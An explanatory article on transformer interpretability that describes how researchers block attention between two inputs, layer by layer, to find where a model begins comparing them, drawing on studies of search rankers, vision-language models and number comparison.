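# Blocking attention between two inputs to find where a transformer starts comparing them

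## Two inputs inside one transformer

A transformer is a type of neural network, first described in 2017, that underlies today's language models and many image models. People often give one transformer two inputs and ask it to judge the pair, such as whether a document answers a search query or whether two shapes in a picture are the same. The network might work out what each input is separately and compare the results only near the end, or it might use information from one input to process the other from the first step. The design allows both, and training, rather than a designer, determines which happens. Researchers test what a trained model does by cutting the connections between the two inputs in some of its layers and measuring how much worse its answers get.

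### Tokens, layers and attention

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An image enters as square patches, one token per patch. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is called a hidden state and written $h_i^{(\ell)}$, and $h_i^{(0)}$ is the vector that enters the first layer. BERT, the Google model that much search-ranking research builds on, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers in its base version, and 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers in its large version.

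Each layer adds to the hidden state at every position rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum at one position the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. Whatever a layer writes there stays available to every later layer, unless a layer in between cancels it by writing the opposite. Below, an input's "stream" means the hidden states at all of its positions, layer by layer.

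Each layer does two things, attention first. A layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and each head uses learned matrices to make three shorter vectors from every hidden state: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. (This "query" has nothing to do with a search query.) With all hidden states taken from the previous layer, and $d$ for the length of the query and key vectors,

$$q_i = W_Q h_i,\qquad k_j = W_K h_j,\qquad v_j = W_V h_j$$

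$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},\qquad o_i = W_O\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j .$$

The fraction is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The number $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, usually described as $i$ "attending to" or "reading" $j$. The head then adds its output $o_i$ to the stream at position $i$.

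After attention, a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) takes the vector at each position and adds its result at that same position. Normalisation steps, omitted from the formulas, also rescale each vector on its own. Attention is therefore the only operation that moves information from one position to another. *Sightline* (2026), a paper on tracing data through applications built on language models, bases its theory on this fact. Some hybrid models are an exception because they replace part of their attention layers with state-space layers, which also carry information across positions. Elhage and colleagues describe the extreme case of a language model with no layers, which can predict the next token only from the current one.

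If two inputs sit at different positions, one can affect the other only through attention weights $a_{ij}$. An experimenter can set these weights to zero, which makes this line of research possible.

What an attention head can read from other positions also depends on its layer. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, a head at layer 3 can use only what other positions hold at that depth, not the richer version that layer 8 will produce. Heads in early layers read something close to raw words or pixels.

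### How a pair is laid out

For a query Q and a document D, BERT takes one sequence:

$$\text{[CLS]}\;\; Q\;\; \text{[SEP]}\;\; D\;\; \text{[SEP]}$$

[CLS] and [SEP] are special tokens that carry no text. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (Lin, Nogueira and Yates, 2021) describes monoBERT, the standard ranker of this type. Each token's input is the sum of three vectors, which represent the token itself, its position in the sequence, and whether it belongs to the first or second text. After the last layer, a small classifier computes a relevance score from only the hidden state at [CLS]. [CLS] is therefore a reader token, a token outside both inputs from which the answer comes. A small leak between the inputs exists before any attention takes place, because a longer query makes the document start later in the sequence, so the document's position vectors depend on the query's length.

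A segment is the block of tokens that belongs to one input, and we call the two segments A and B. A segment can also be part of an image. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) trained vision transformers to classify two coloured shapes in one image as the same or different. Each shape filled exactly one patch or exactly four. A and B are the patches filled by the two shapes, and the rest of the image is background.

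Put all the weights $a_{ij}$ of one head into a square matrix, with a row for each reading token and a column for each token it reads, and the segments cut that matrix into blocks:

| Reading token | reads A | reads B | reads other tokens (O) |
|---|---|---|---|
| in A | A←A | A←B | A←O |
| in B | B←A | B←B | B←O |
| other (O) | O←A | O←B | O←O |

B←A means that B's tokens attend to A's, so information passes from A to B, in the direction of the arrow. The blocks A←B and B←A make up cross-segment attention. BERT is bidirectional, so any token can attend to any other, and all nine blocks are in use. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2026) treats [CLS] and each of the two [SEP] tokens as separate parts, which gives five parts and 25 blocks.

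Most chat models are causal decoders, which produce text from left to right. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). Suppose a prompt contains A, then B, then a question about them, then the position where the model gives its answer. A's tokens all come before B's, so the block A←B is zero in every layer and A's stream does not depend on B. The comparison could still happen in B's tokens, which can attend to A, or at the question tokens and the answer position, which can attend to both inputs. In the second case, the model doesn't need B←A at all. Putting B before A reverses which input can attend to the other.

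### Bi-encoders and cross-encoders

Search engineers have long been able to process a query and a document either separately or together. A bi-encoder runs a transformer on each text separately to get one vector per text, then compares the vectors with a simple operation such as an inner product. A cross-encoder such as monoBERT takes both texts in a single sequence, so every layer can combine information from them.

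A bi-encoder computes a document's vector independently of the query, so a search engine can compute the vectors for its whole collection ahead of time. A cross-encoder usually ranks better, but it needs a full forward pass for each query-document pair (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026). In practice, a faster method picks perhaps a hundred or a thousand candidates, and the cross-encoder reorders only those.

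"Ranks better" has a standard measure, nDCG@10. Human assessors give each document a relevance grade, and $r_i$ is the grade of the document that the system put at rank $i$. Lin and colleagues define the score as

$$\text{DCG@10}=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{2^{r_i}-1}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad \text{nDCG@10}=\frac{\text{DCG@10}}{\text{DCG@10 of the ideal order}} .$$

A document of grade 3 contributes 7 and one of grade 1 contributes 1, and the denominator reduces the contribution of documents further down the list. If only one relevant document exists, the score is 1 when it is ranked first, 0.5 when it is third, and 0 when it is eleventh. Researchers average the score over queries and often multiply it by 100. On a standard 2019 test set, *MICE* (Vast, Morand and colleagues, 2026) reports 51.2 for the keyword formula BM25 and 73.8 for a small cross-encoder that reordered BM25's top thousand documents.

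### Encode first, or interleave

A cross-encoder can mix its inputs in every layer, but it may not use this ability in all of them. In 2020, Zhan and colleagues proposed that monoBERT works in stages. As Lin and colleagues summarize it, the lower layers mainly build representations of the texts, and the higher layers capture the interactions between them. If this encode-first hypothesis is right, a cross-encoder behaves like a bi-encoder for part of its depth, and cross-segment attention in the lower layers has little effect on the score.

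The rival hypothesis is that the model encodes and compares the two texts at the same time. Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues argue for it using evidence from three BERT-based rankers with 12 or 24 layers. One of their methods estimates how much each attention head contributes to the score, and the other learns how much information transfer it can suppress while preserving the predictions. Both pointed to transfers between query and document in the same early and middle layers as transfers within each text. This would make sense if there are two kinds of match. A ranker can match the word "jaguar" across the texts before processing either, but it needs context to tell the animal from the car. Consistent with this, they found heads in the early and middle layers that link identical tokens, and heads in the last layers that link tokens related in meaning. The evidence is only suggestive, because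 their contribution estimates also flagged transfers into the [SEP] tokens, which they concluded carry no useful content.

Results from images partly support encode-first. In a vision transformer pretrained with CLIP, a method that matches images to captions, Lepori and colleagues found that each shape's patches attended strongly to one another through the first six layers, with a peak at layer 3. Attention between the two shapes peaked at layer 6. But a model trained from scratch on the same task had almost no attention heads that stayed within one object, and a model pretrained with a different method, DINO, showed no such sequence on a harder version of the task. Whether encoding comes before comparison may well depend on the model.

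Distinguishing encoding from comparison helps diagnose errors. A model that wrongly calls two shapes the same may have encoded their colours incorrectly, or it may have encoded the shapes well but failed to compare them. Lepori and colleagues found that a fault at either stage could keep a model from learning a general solution. Repairing one stage was enough for simple relations, but more complex ones needed both stages intact.

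The other reason is to save computation. If the first four of twelve layers do no useful mixing, a search engine could run those four on every document once, store the results, and skip a third of the document's layers for each query. Stored document states stay valid as long as no information reaches the document from the query, directly or through a third token, so D←Q has to be blocked but Q←D can stay. Current systems already take advantage of this. *Lychee-Reranker* (2026) describes a ranker in which an encoder produces reusable document representations and a decoder reads them while it processes the query.

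### Why attention maps and probes are not enough

Attention weights show the layer where A's tokens begin to attend to B's, but they are not reliable evidence of when the two inputs start to interact. A weight measures how much of a value vector a head copied, and later layers may not use what was copied. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, describes the early evidence. In 2019, Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention patterns could give identical predictions. The same year, Serrano and Smith found that removing heavily attended tokens often changed little, while removing lightly attended ones was sometimes catastrophic.

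*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) studied Laya, a 28-layer bidirectional encoder that picks one of several options. Each option has a name and a description, and the model computes the option's score from a marker token placed in front of it. When the researchers moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, one fine-tuned version still followed the name in 66.9% of 320 cases. Blocking the markers from reading their own option's name in layers 14 to 17 (counted from zero) reduced this to 16.2%, while accuracy on unaltered questions hardly changed. The researchers then tested whether attention mass, the total weight a token gives to a group of tokens, would have pointed to the same parts of the model. Across windows of four layers it was a fair guide, with a rank correlation of 0.73 between mass and the effect of blocking, though this rests on only 13 overlapping windows. Across the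 448 individual heads, the correlation between a head's mass and the effect of disabling it was 0.01.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's hidden states. Its success shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, and its failure may only mean that the probe was too simple. In Laya, a probe could decode the option's name from the marker's state at layer 0, far below the layers where reading the name affected the choice.

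Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, show the same thing in a setting where the right method is known. They trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets correctly. A probe could recover how deeply nested each position was, yet erasing the directions the probe found did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking a single attention link, from the closing bracket to its partner, cut accuracy on long-distance pairs by almost 97 percentage points, compared with about 1.4 for a random link. Further tests indicated that the erased information helps to direct the attention, so calling it "unused" would be too strong. The models are also tiny and the task depends on finding one token, which makes a clean result more likely.

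A large attention weight from B to A in layer 2 therefore does not establish that the model has started comparing them, and neither does a probe that finds traces of A in B's stream. An intervention tests dependence directly, because the experimenter changes the computation and measures the output. The experimenter can block attention between the inputs up to a chosen layer, or replace one input's stream with activations from another run. The results can surprise even people who know the architecture well. Before running their experiments, Khan and colleagues predicted in writing that Laya would read the names in the first third of its layers.

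## What it can mean for interaction to begin

When researchers write that a model "starts comparing" inputs A and B at some layer, they may mean any of four events. The first is dependence, when B's hidden states start to depend on A. The second is use, when that dependence starts to affect the answer. The third is relation, when the model combines features of A and B into a relation such as "same" or "larger". The fourth is delivery, when the result of the comparison reaches the reader token. These events can happen in different layers of the same model, so finding the layer where one happens doesn't establish where the others do.

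### A test for each event

Each event has its own counterfactual test. For dependence, keep B and swap A for another input A′ of the same length. (A longer A would shift B's position vectors.) Dependence begins at the first layer $\ell$ where some position $j$ in B has a different hidden state:

$$h_j^{(\ell)}(A,B)\neq h_j^{(\ell)}(A',B).$$

Taken literally, this test almost always gives the first layer. Softmax weights are always positive, so a trace of A enters B's stream as soon as B←A is open. Getting a more informative answer requires deciding how large a difference counts. The literal test can still show that two inputs have not yet interacted. For example, vision-language models use a separate image encoder to turn images into tokens for the language model. In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhang (2026) altered the first of two images given to one such model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and found that the encoder's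 output for the second image did not change, so dependence between the two can begin only inside the language model.

To find where use begins, researchers can run the model on (A, B) but replace B's hidden states after layer $\ell$ with those from a run on (A′, B), a method called patching. B is identical in both runs, so the patch changes only the information from A in B's hidden states. Use begins at the first layer where the patch changes the answer. A patch with no effect is weaker evidence, since later layers can still attend to the original A and overwrite the patched information.

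Relation is harder to test, because a state that merely holds both ingredients can look like a verdict. Suppose a model compares two numbers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and the hidden state at one position is

$$x = v_1 f_1(y_1) + v_2 f_2(y_2),$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are different directions and $f_1$ and $f_2$ are similar functions that grow with the numbers. Nothing has compared the numbers yet. But a linear probe can take the first component, subtract the second and read off the sign, so it will identify the larger number almost perfectly.

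One way to tell a sum from a verdict is to vary both inputs and compute

$$\Delta = x(y_1,y_2)-x(y_1',y_2)-x(y_1,y_2')+x(y_1',y_2').$$

$\Delta$ is zero when the state is a sum of separate contributions from the two inputs. Suppose instead that the state is 1 when the first number is larger and 0 otherwise. If the first number is 60 or 20 and the second is 40 or 10, then $\Delta = 1-0-1+1 = 1$. Statisticians call a non-zero $\Delta$ an interaction effect. It doesn't prove that the model has computed a verdict about the pair, because softmax and normalisation make $\Delta$ slightly non-zero almost everywhere, and A might simply change how the model encodes B.

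Patching helps distinguish a component that holds the verdict from one that holds only the first number. It copies the component's activation from a run on (30, 10), where the first number is larger, into a run on (20, 50). If the component holds only the first number, the model now compares 30 with 50 and still picks the second. If it holds the verdict, the model switches to the first. A component that held both numbers would also cause the switch, so the test also needs $\Delta$.

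Delivery is tested by patching only the reader token. It begins at the first layer where replacing that token's state with one from a pair with the opposite verdict reverses the answer. Here too, a reader state that contains both numbers but no comparison of them would pass this test.

### Dependence that does not help

Images in the same prompt can affect one another's hidden states even when the question concerns only one of them. *Mitigating Cross-Image Information Leakage in Multi-Image Understanding with Large Vision-Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly picks "yellow tulips" as the caption for a single picture. When the prompt also includes a picture of roses, the model picks "yellow tulips and red roses" instead.

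To look for this mixing inside the models, they averaged the final hidden states over each image's tokens and computed the cosine similarity between images, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They did this both with a separate run for each image and with all the images in one run. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, joint processing made the states of different images clearly more alike. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the average similarity rose from 0.340 to 0.366, and in Qwen2.5-VL-7B it barely changed, from 0.336 to 0.335.

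The rise in similarity is expected if the images' states depend on one another, although part of it could come from the images sitting later in a longer prompt. It doesn't show when the interaction begins, because only the final states were measured. It is also a poor guide to harm. With two images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose merged captions more often although similarity did not rise, while Qwen3-VL-8B chose them less often although similarity did rise. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy still fell from 85.3% to 76.7%. Similarity is also an indirect measure of interaction, because B's states can depend heavily on A without becoming more like A's.

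Much of the harm from irrelevant images may not pass through the image states. Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Question*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B about one image while the prompt also contained five irrelevant ones. Blocking text tokens from attending to the irrelevant images in layers 9 to 17 fixed 47% of the failures those images had caused and made 5% of the previously correct answers wrong. A mask in the same layers that kept image tokens from attending to anything earlier in the prompt, including other images, fixed only 10% of the failures and made 57% of the correct answers wrong. The two masks are not quite comparable, since the second also cut the images off from earlier text, but it left most of the failures in place.

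Special tokens mark where each image starts and ends, but *Enhancing Multi-Image Understanding through Delimiter Token Scaling* (2026) finds that they only partly separate the images. Complete separation would not be desirable, because dependence between images can be necessary for some questions even if it is useless for others. Park and colleagues had models answer about each image in a separate run and then combine the written answers. All six models did worse this way on MIRB, a benchmark whose questions often concern several images together, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 50.5% to 38.2%.

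### From two numbers to a verdict

The most detailed account of a comparison inside a language model concerns a very simple task. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) gave the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct one worked example and then a sentence to complete, such as "The maximum of 99 and 61 is". The model answers correctly for every pair of distinct two-digit numbers.

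Researchers patched activations from a run where the first number was larger (99 and 61) into a run where it was smaller (12 and 61). When the patch succeeded, the model answered 12, not 99. So the later layers use the position of the larger number, and the model then outputs whatever number is there.

The computation takes place at the position of the second number:

1. Up to layer 13, the magnitude of each number lies along a single direction at that number's own position.
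2. In layer 14, one attention head (head 14) attends from the second number to the first, whatever its value, and copies its magnitude across. The residual stream adds this to what is already there, which gives the sum $x$ defined above. The two directions are almost perpendicular, so the numbers do not interfere with each other.
3. Neurons in layer 14's MLP then work on limited ranges. Some respond only when the numbers fall in a certain range, and others compare the two numbers within such a range.
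4. Neurons in layer 15's MLP combine these local results. They respond positively when the second number is larger and negatively otherwise, over the whole range, and together they write the verdict along a single direction.

The table shows the share of 400 test cases in which a patch at the second number's position produced the switch, judged by the first digit of the answer. The two runs differ in the first number in one column and in the second number in the other.

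| What the patch replaced | First number differs | Second number differs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state after layer 13 | 0.000 | 0.980 |
| First number's direction, in the output of head 14 | 0.460 | 0.000 |
| Plane of both numbers' directions, layer 14 before the MLP | 0.810 | 0.948 |
| Whole state after layer 14 | 0.825 | 0.985 |
| Verdict direction after layer 15 | 1.000 | 0.655 |

The first column shows the results of the test for use. Patching after layer 13 never produces the switch, while patching after layer 14 produces it in 82.5% of cases. The second number's position could attend to the first number from the first layer on, so it depended on the first number in the literal sense long before layer 14, but the information it had received by layer 13 was not enough to change the answer.

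The row for the plane shows why probes mislead here. At that point a linear probe can already decode the verdict, as Hindupur and colleagues note, but the MLP neurons that compare the numbers have not yet acted. Relation therefore comes just after use. The model brings the numbers together in layer 14's attention and finishes comparing them in layer 15.

The last row is the best evidence that the layer-15 direction holds a verdict. The researchers fitted the direction on pairs that differed in the first number. If it carried only that number, it should have failed when the second number changed, as the direction from head 14 did. It worked in 65.5% of those cases, which suggests that it holds roughly, but not purely, a verdict.

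In a version with three numbers, the model computes at the second and third positions whether that number is the largest so far. Delivery happens in layer 20, where a head that attends mostly to the position of the largest number carries the result to the final token. Patching the final token's whole state had little effect before that layer. At layer 20, the average effect rose from 0.09 to 0.55, on a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is roughly the gap between the two runs. So this model forms the result about five layers before delivering it to the final token.

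These results call for some caution because the researchers found several of the directions with distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it changes the answer. Such training can find shortcuts that the model does not normally use. This is a particular concern at the first number's position after layer 13, where patching the trained direction worked in 94% of cases but patching the whole state, which contains that direction, worked in only 7%. The account is more believable because freezing just 12 neurons across the two MLPs significantly weakened the effect of patching the plane. But the experiments mostly show that this route is sufficient, and the researchers do not claim that the model needs it.

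### When the comparison comes in pieces

Units complicate the picture. In "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?", the larger numeral belongs to the smaller length. A model that encoded first would convert each quantity to a common scale and then compare. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, argue that this does not fully explain what language models do. They split the correct rule into two parts,

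$$\underbrace{\log r_1-\log r_2}_{\text{numerals}}+\underbrace{\log s_1-\log s_2}_{\text{units}},$$

where $r$ is the numeral and $s$ the size of the unit. The first quantity is larger when the total is positive. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, with logarithms to base 10, the numerals contribute about 1.96 and the units −2, for a total of −0.04. Accuracy drops sharply in such close cases, where the two parts pull in opposite directions.

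To find out what the model computes, they trained subspaces of the hidden state to represent the numeral difference and the unit difference. They then replaced the contents of each subspace with values from a different source run and checked whether the answer followed the sign of the new total. In Qwen3-4B-Base, this worked best around the last token of the second quantity, which is the earliest position where a left-to-right model has access to both numerals and both units. The model could have combined them later, at the words "The answer is", so the result suggests that it combines them as soon as it can.

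In every layer that Sasaki and colleagues report, subspaces for the difference between the numerals and the difference between the units also steered the answer better than subspaces for the two lengths on a common scale. If this reflects the model's normal computation, there is no single layer where it starts relating the two lengths. It would relate numeral to numeral and unit to unit, and might never work out either length in full.

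Their other evidence for this is less decisive than it first appears. In close cases, a linear formula based only on which numeral and which unit was larger explained 76% of the variance in the model's preferences, against 3.5% for a formula that used the two quantities on a common scale. But when the first formula instead used the exact differences between the numerals and between the units, it explained only 6%. Most of the gain therefore comes from using coarse cues rather than from pairing numeral with numeral. The interventions are stronger evidence, but the common-scale subspaces also did better than chance, and the researchers say their methods do not single out one mechanism.

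### Verdicts that never reach the answer

A model can also compute the relation between two inputs and still answer incorrectly. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models with 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt identified the larger number with over 90% accuracy, while the models' answers were right only 50–70% of the time. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 96% and 50%.

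A probe can succeed when a model holds only the two magnitudes side by side, so its success doesn't establish that the model has reached a verdict and merely fails to put it into words. For four of the seven models, however, the probe was much more accurate than a comparison of the separately decoded magnitudes, especially for close numbers, which is some evidence that those models represent more than the two magnitudes. The prompts also differed, since the models saw a worked example before answering and the prompts used for probing didn't include one. Two models almost always named the second number whatever its value. Yuchi and colleagues speculate that accurate representations form too late in the network for the model to use them in its answer.

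Zhang tested directly whether a model uses the result of a comparison. The first image contained a marked shape or point, and the model had to find its match among four candidates in the second. When the match was an exact copy of an irregular shape, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 41% of the time, but a probe on the answer position reached 64%. Removing the part of the hidden state that the probe relied on, or amplifying it up to fourfold, changed the model's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The answer position contained information about the correct match, but by the standard of the patching test the model did not use it, at least not along the directions that the probe found.

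The result was different for real photographs, where the model had to match corresponding points on different objects of the same kind. Its accuracy was 44%, and the probe on the answer position did no better. Comparing the hidden states at the relevant places in the two images did 16 percentage points better than that probe, so the image tokens contained the information needed for a match, but the model hardly compared it. In the attention heads that link the two images, the correct candidate attended to the marked point only 1.3 times as strongly as the wrong ones did, compared with about ten times for exact copies. The same model can therefore fail at relation on one task and at delivery on another.

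### When only the reader compares

The definitions so far are all based on A's influence on B's stream. Suppose A and B never read each other, but the reader token reads both. Its attention heads collect a feature from each segment, and its MLP compares them. B's states never depend on A, so by those definitions neither dependence nor use begins, even though the model compares the two inputs. Relation occurs at the reader, at the same moment as delivery.

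The definition of dependence therefore has to cover every position, so that interaction begins when any single state depends on both inputs. This also covers the same-different vision transformers of Lepori and colleagues, where either shape can attend to the other. The definition of use is harder to fix. If the experimenter patches the reader's state from a run on (A′, B), the answer can change as soon as the reader holds a needed feature of A, even if it has received no information from B. Patching one input at a time at the reader therefore cannot show when the comparison begins. The experimenter has to vary both inputs and look for a non-zero $\Delta$ that affects the answer.

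There is evidence that the final token can do this kind of work. GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, can continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a two-digit number above 32. Hanna and colleagues worked out how in 2023, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) summarizes their account. At the final position, eight attention heads in layers 5 to 9 fetch the "32", and the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 carry out the comparison there. The example covers only half of the hard case, because the prompt contains only one of the two numbers and the model supplies the other.

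Researchers have imposed this arrangement on images. *More Images, More Problems?* (2026) describes a mask that lets image tokens attend only within their own image while text tokens can attend to all the images, and reports that this constraint is effective. Any comparison between images must then happen in the text tokens, though not necessarily in the reader itself. In the unmasked model that Huynh and colleagues studied, more than 90% of the reader's attention went to text, while 10–15% of the question tokens' attention went to the images. The question's tokens may therefore collect information from the images and pass the result to the reader.

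If a model compares its inputs entirely outside the two segments, an experimenter can block A←B and B←A in every layer without reducing accuracy. A relay token, which carries information from one segment to the other, can hide an interaction in much the same way.

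## Blocking attention between the inputs up to a chosen layer

Blocking attention between two inputs takes a few lines of code and can keep them separate for any number of layers without changing the rest of the network. Suppose a 12-layer model scores just as well when attention between its inputs is blocked in layers 1 to 4. Concluding that the model doesn't start comparing them until layer 5 requires four premises that the experiment doesn't check.

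### The procedure

1. Assign every token to A, to B or to neither. The last group includes [CLS], instructions and the final position.
2. Choose the direction to block: B←A, A←B or both.
3. Choose a cutoff layer $c$, from 0 (no block) to the number of layers $L$.
4. In layers 1 to $c$, in every attention head, set the score of each blocked pair to minus infinity before the softmax.
5. Run the model on a test set and record its score $S(c)$.
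6. Repeat for every $c$ and plot $S(c)$ against $c$.

Step 4 amounts to adding a mask $M$ to the attention formula:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}+M_{ij})}{\sum_m\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}+M_{im})},\qquad M_{ij}=\begin{cases}-\infty & \text{if } i \text{ may not read } j \text{ in this layer}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Since $\exp(-\infty)=0$, position $i$ gives position $j$ no attention weight and copies nothing from it. Causal decoders already use a mask like this to hide later tokens, and *What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024) adds a second mask to that one. *From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026), a study of how vision-language models separate an image into objects, attaches a small function to each layer to change the scores while the model runs. Neither method changes the trained weights.

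Blocking a position does, however, raise the attention weights on the remaining positions, because the weights still have to sum to one. If three positions have weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, blocking the first raises the other two to 0.73 and 0.27. The block therefore removes one value vector and amplifies the rest, although some variants delete only the blocked position's content and keep the original weights.

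If a model generates its answer over several steps, the experimenter also has to decide when the block applies, because newly generated tokens can attend to both inputs too. Huynh and colleagues applied their block only while the model processed the prompt. *VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of models that control robots, also describes blocks that apply while the model generates its actions.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) coined the name "attention knockout" in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They took the idea from genetics, where biologists disable a gene to learn what it does. To learn how the language models GPT-2 and GPT-J complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", they stopped the last position from attending to "Beats Music" in a few neighbouring layers at a time. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the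 right answer by up to 60%. Keeping two inputs apart in the lower layers is an older idea. In *MICE*, Vast and colleagues trace its use in search ranking to PreTTR, a 2020 model that processes the query and the document separately at first.

The plot of $S(c)$ gives the latest sufficient start, which is the largest cutoff $c$ at which a prefix block (a block on layers 1 to $c$) causes no measurable loss. If it is 4, the model first needs attention between the inputs in layer 5. Layer numbers can differ by one between papers, because Vast and colleagues use "first interaction layer" for the last layer they can block, and others number the first layer zero. Vast and colleagues also train a new model for each mask, whereas the procedure above is a frozen-weight test, which changes only the trained model's attention.

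Two further measurements are needed to interpret the curve. The first is performance with attention between the segments blocked at every layer ($c=L$). If this doesn't reduce performance, the model doesn't need cross-segment attention, and a flat curve can't show when the comparison starts. The second is a control. Khan and colleagues point out that a knockout changes the computation rather than the input, so some of the damage may be unrelated to the link under study. They therefore blocked other kinds of link in the same layers, including those from each option's marker token to the other options, which would show whether the model compares the options directly at the marker tokens.

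### Which layers to block

A prefix block is only one way to choose the layers, and each choice tests something different.

| Block | Layers closed | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 1 to $c$ | Can the model do without the early exchange if the later exchange stays open? |
| Suffix | $s$ to $L$ | Is the exchange before layer $s$ already enough? |
| Window | A few layers around $\ell$ | Does exchange near layer $\ell$ matter while all other layers stay open? |
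| Single layer | $\ell$ only | Does exchange in this one layer matter? |
| Full | 1 to $L$ | Does the model need this exchange anywhere? |

Kaduri and colleagues used suffix blocks on InternVL2-76B, a large vision-language model, while it described pictures. They stopped text tokens from attending to image tokens from a chosen layer onwards and scored how well the description still named the same objects. The score rose steeply as the starting layer moved from 20 to 40, and blocks that started after layer 40 made almost no difference. So by layer 40 the text tokens had already received nearly all the image information needed for the description.

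*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) gives another reason to use suffix blocks. The common method of decoding an intermediate hidden state directly into words in effect skips all later layers. To match that method, the researchers disabled attention in every layer after the chosen one, although they note that disabling it only in a window of layers might have restored more of the model's accuracy.

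Blocking windows of layers is better for finding several separate stages. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, gave LLaVA-1.5-13b, a 40-layer vision-language model, an image followed by a question. They blocked the question's tokens from reading the image in windows of nine layers. They report the relative change in the probability of the correct answer, $(p_2-p_1)/p_1$, where $p_1$ is the probability in the normal run and $p_2$ is the probability with the block. The probability fell by about 60% on average when the window was centred on the first five layers. It fell again around layer 10, by an average of about 21% on four of the six types of question and by less on the other two. Finer blocks suggested that the first stage carries a general impression of the image and the second carries details of the objects in question.

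A prefix curve would probably have missed the second stage, since any prefix block that reaches layer 10 also blocks the first five layers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) gives an example of this, using prompt tokens that make a model change language. The paper blocks access to those tokens in three ways. Blocking one layer at a time identified layers 0 and 17. Blocking layers from 0 upwards disrupted the language switch immediately, and it never recovered as more layers were added, so the curve did not reveal layer 17. Blocking only the late layers did not disrupt the switch.

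Single-layer blocks often miss things for a different reason. Information blocked between two positions in one layer can pass in the next, because the residual stream still holds it. *VLA-Trace* uses windows of three, five or seven layers to make this less likely, and Geva and colleagues give a similar reason for their windows. The best width is a compromise between blocking the information and locating where it passes. *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) tried widths from 1 to 11 layers on a speaker-recognition task, using models that take in sound and video. Widths of 1 and 3 gave shallow, noisy drops because the information went around the block, while a width of 11 blurred the location. The researchers settled on 7, in models with 28 or 36 layers.

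A prefix block stops information from passing between the inputs up to the chosen layer, but later layers may still make the same comparison. A suffix block prevents this, but information may already have passed between the inputs in earlier layers. Researchers can therefore learn more about when a comparison starts from both curves than from either alone.

### Why a complete prefix block equals separate encoding

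If a prefix block stops attention in both directions and leaves no indirect path between A and B, it has exactly the same effect as running A and B separately through layers 1 to $c$, joining the results, and continuing as normal.

To see why, we divide all the tokens into two groups, $T_A$ and $T_B$, each containing one segment and any special tokens that go with it. In layers 1 to $c$, no token can attend to tokens in the other group. We compare this run with one that contains only $T_A$, in which every token keeps its original position index and segment label.

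Before layer 1, the hidden states of $T_A$ are identical in the two runs, because each depends only on its token, its position and its label. Suppose they are still identical after layer $\ell-1$, where $\ell\le c$. Write $s_{ij}$ for the score $q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$. For two tokens $i$ and $j$ in $T_A$, the attention weight in the blocked run is

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m\in T_A}\exp(s_{im})+\sum_{m\in T_B}\exp(-\infty)}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m\in T_A}\exp(s_{im})}.$$

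The terms from B vanish from the denominator as well as the numerator, which leaves exactly the weight from the run without B. The MLP and the normalisation steps work on each position alone, so the states are also identical after layer $\ell$. The same argument applies to B. By induction it holds up to layer $c$, and the whole blocked model computes

$$F_c(A,B)=E_{c+1:L}\big(\,[\,E_{1:c}(A)\,;\,E_{1:c}(B)\,]\,\big),$$

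where $E_{1:c}$ stands for the first $c$ layers, $E_{c+1:L}$ for the rest, and the semicolon for placing the two sets of states side by side.

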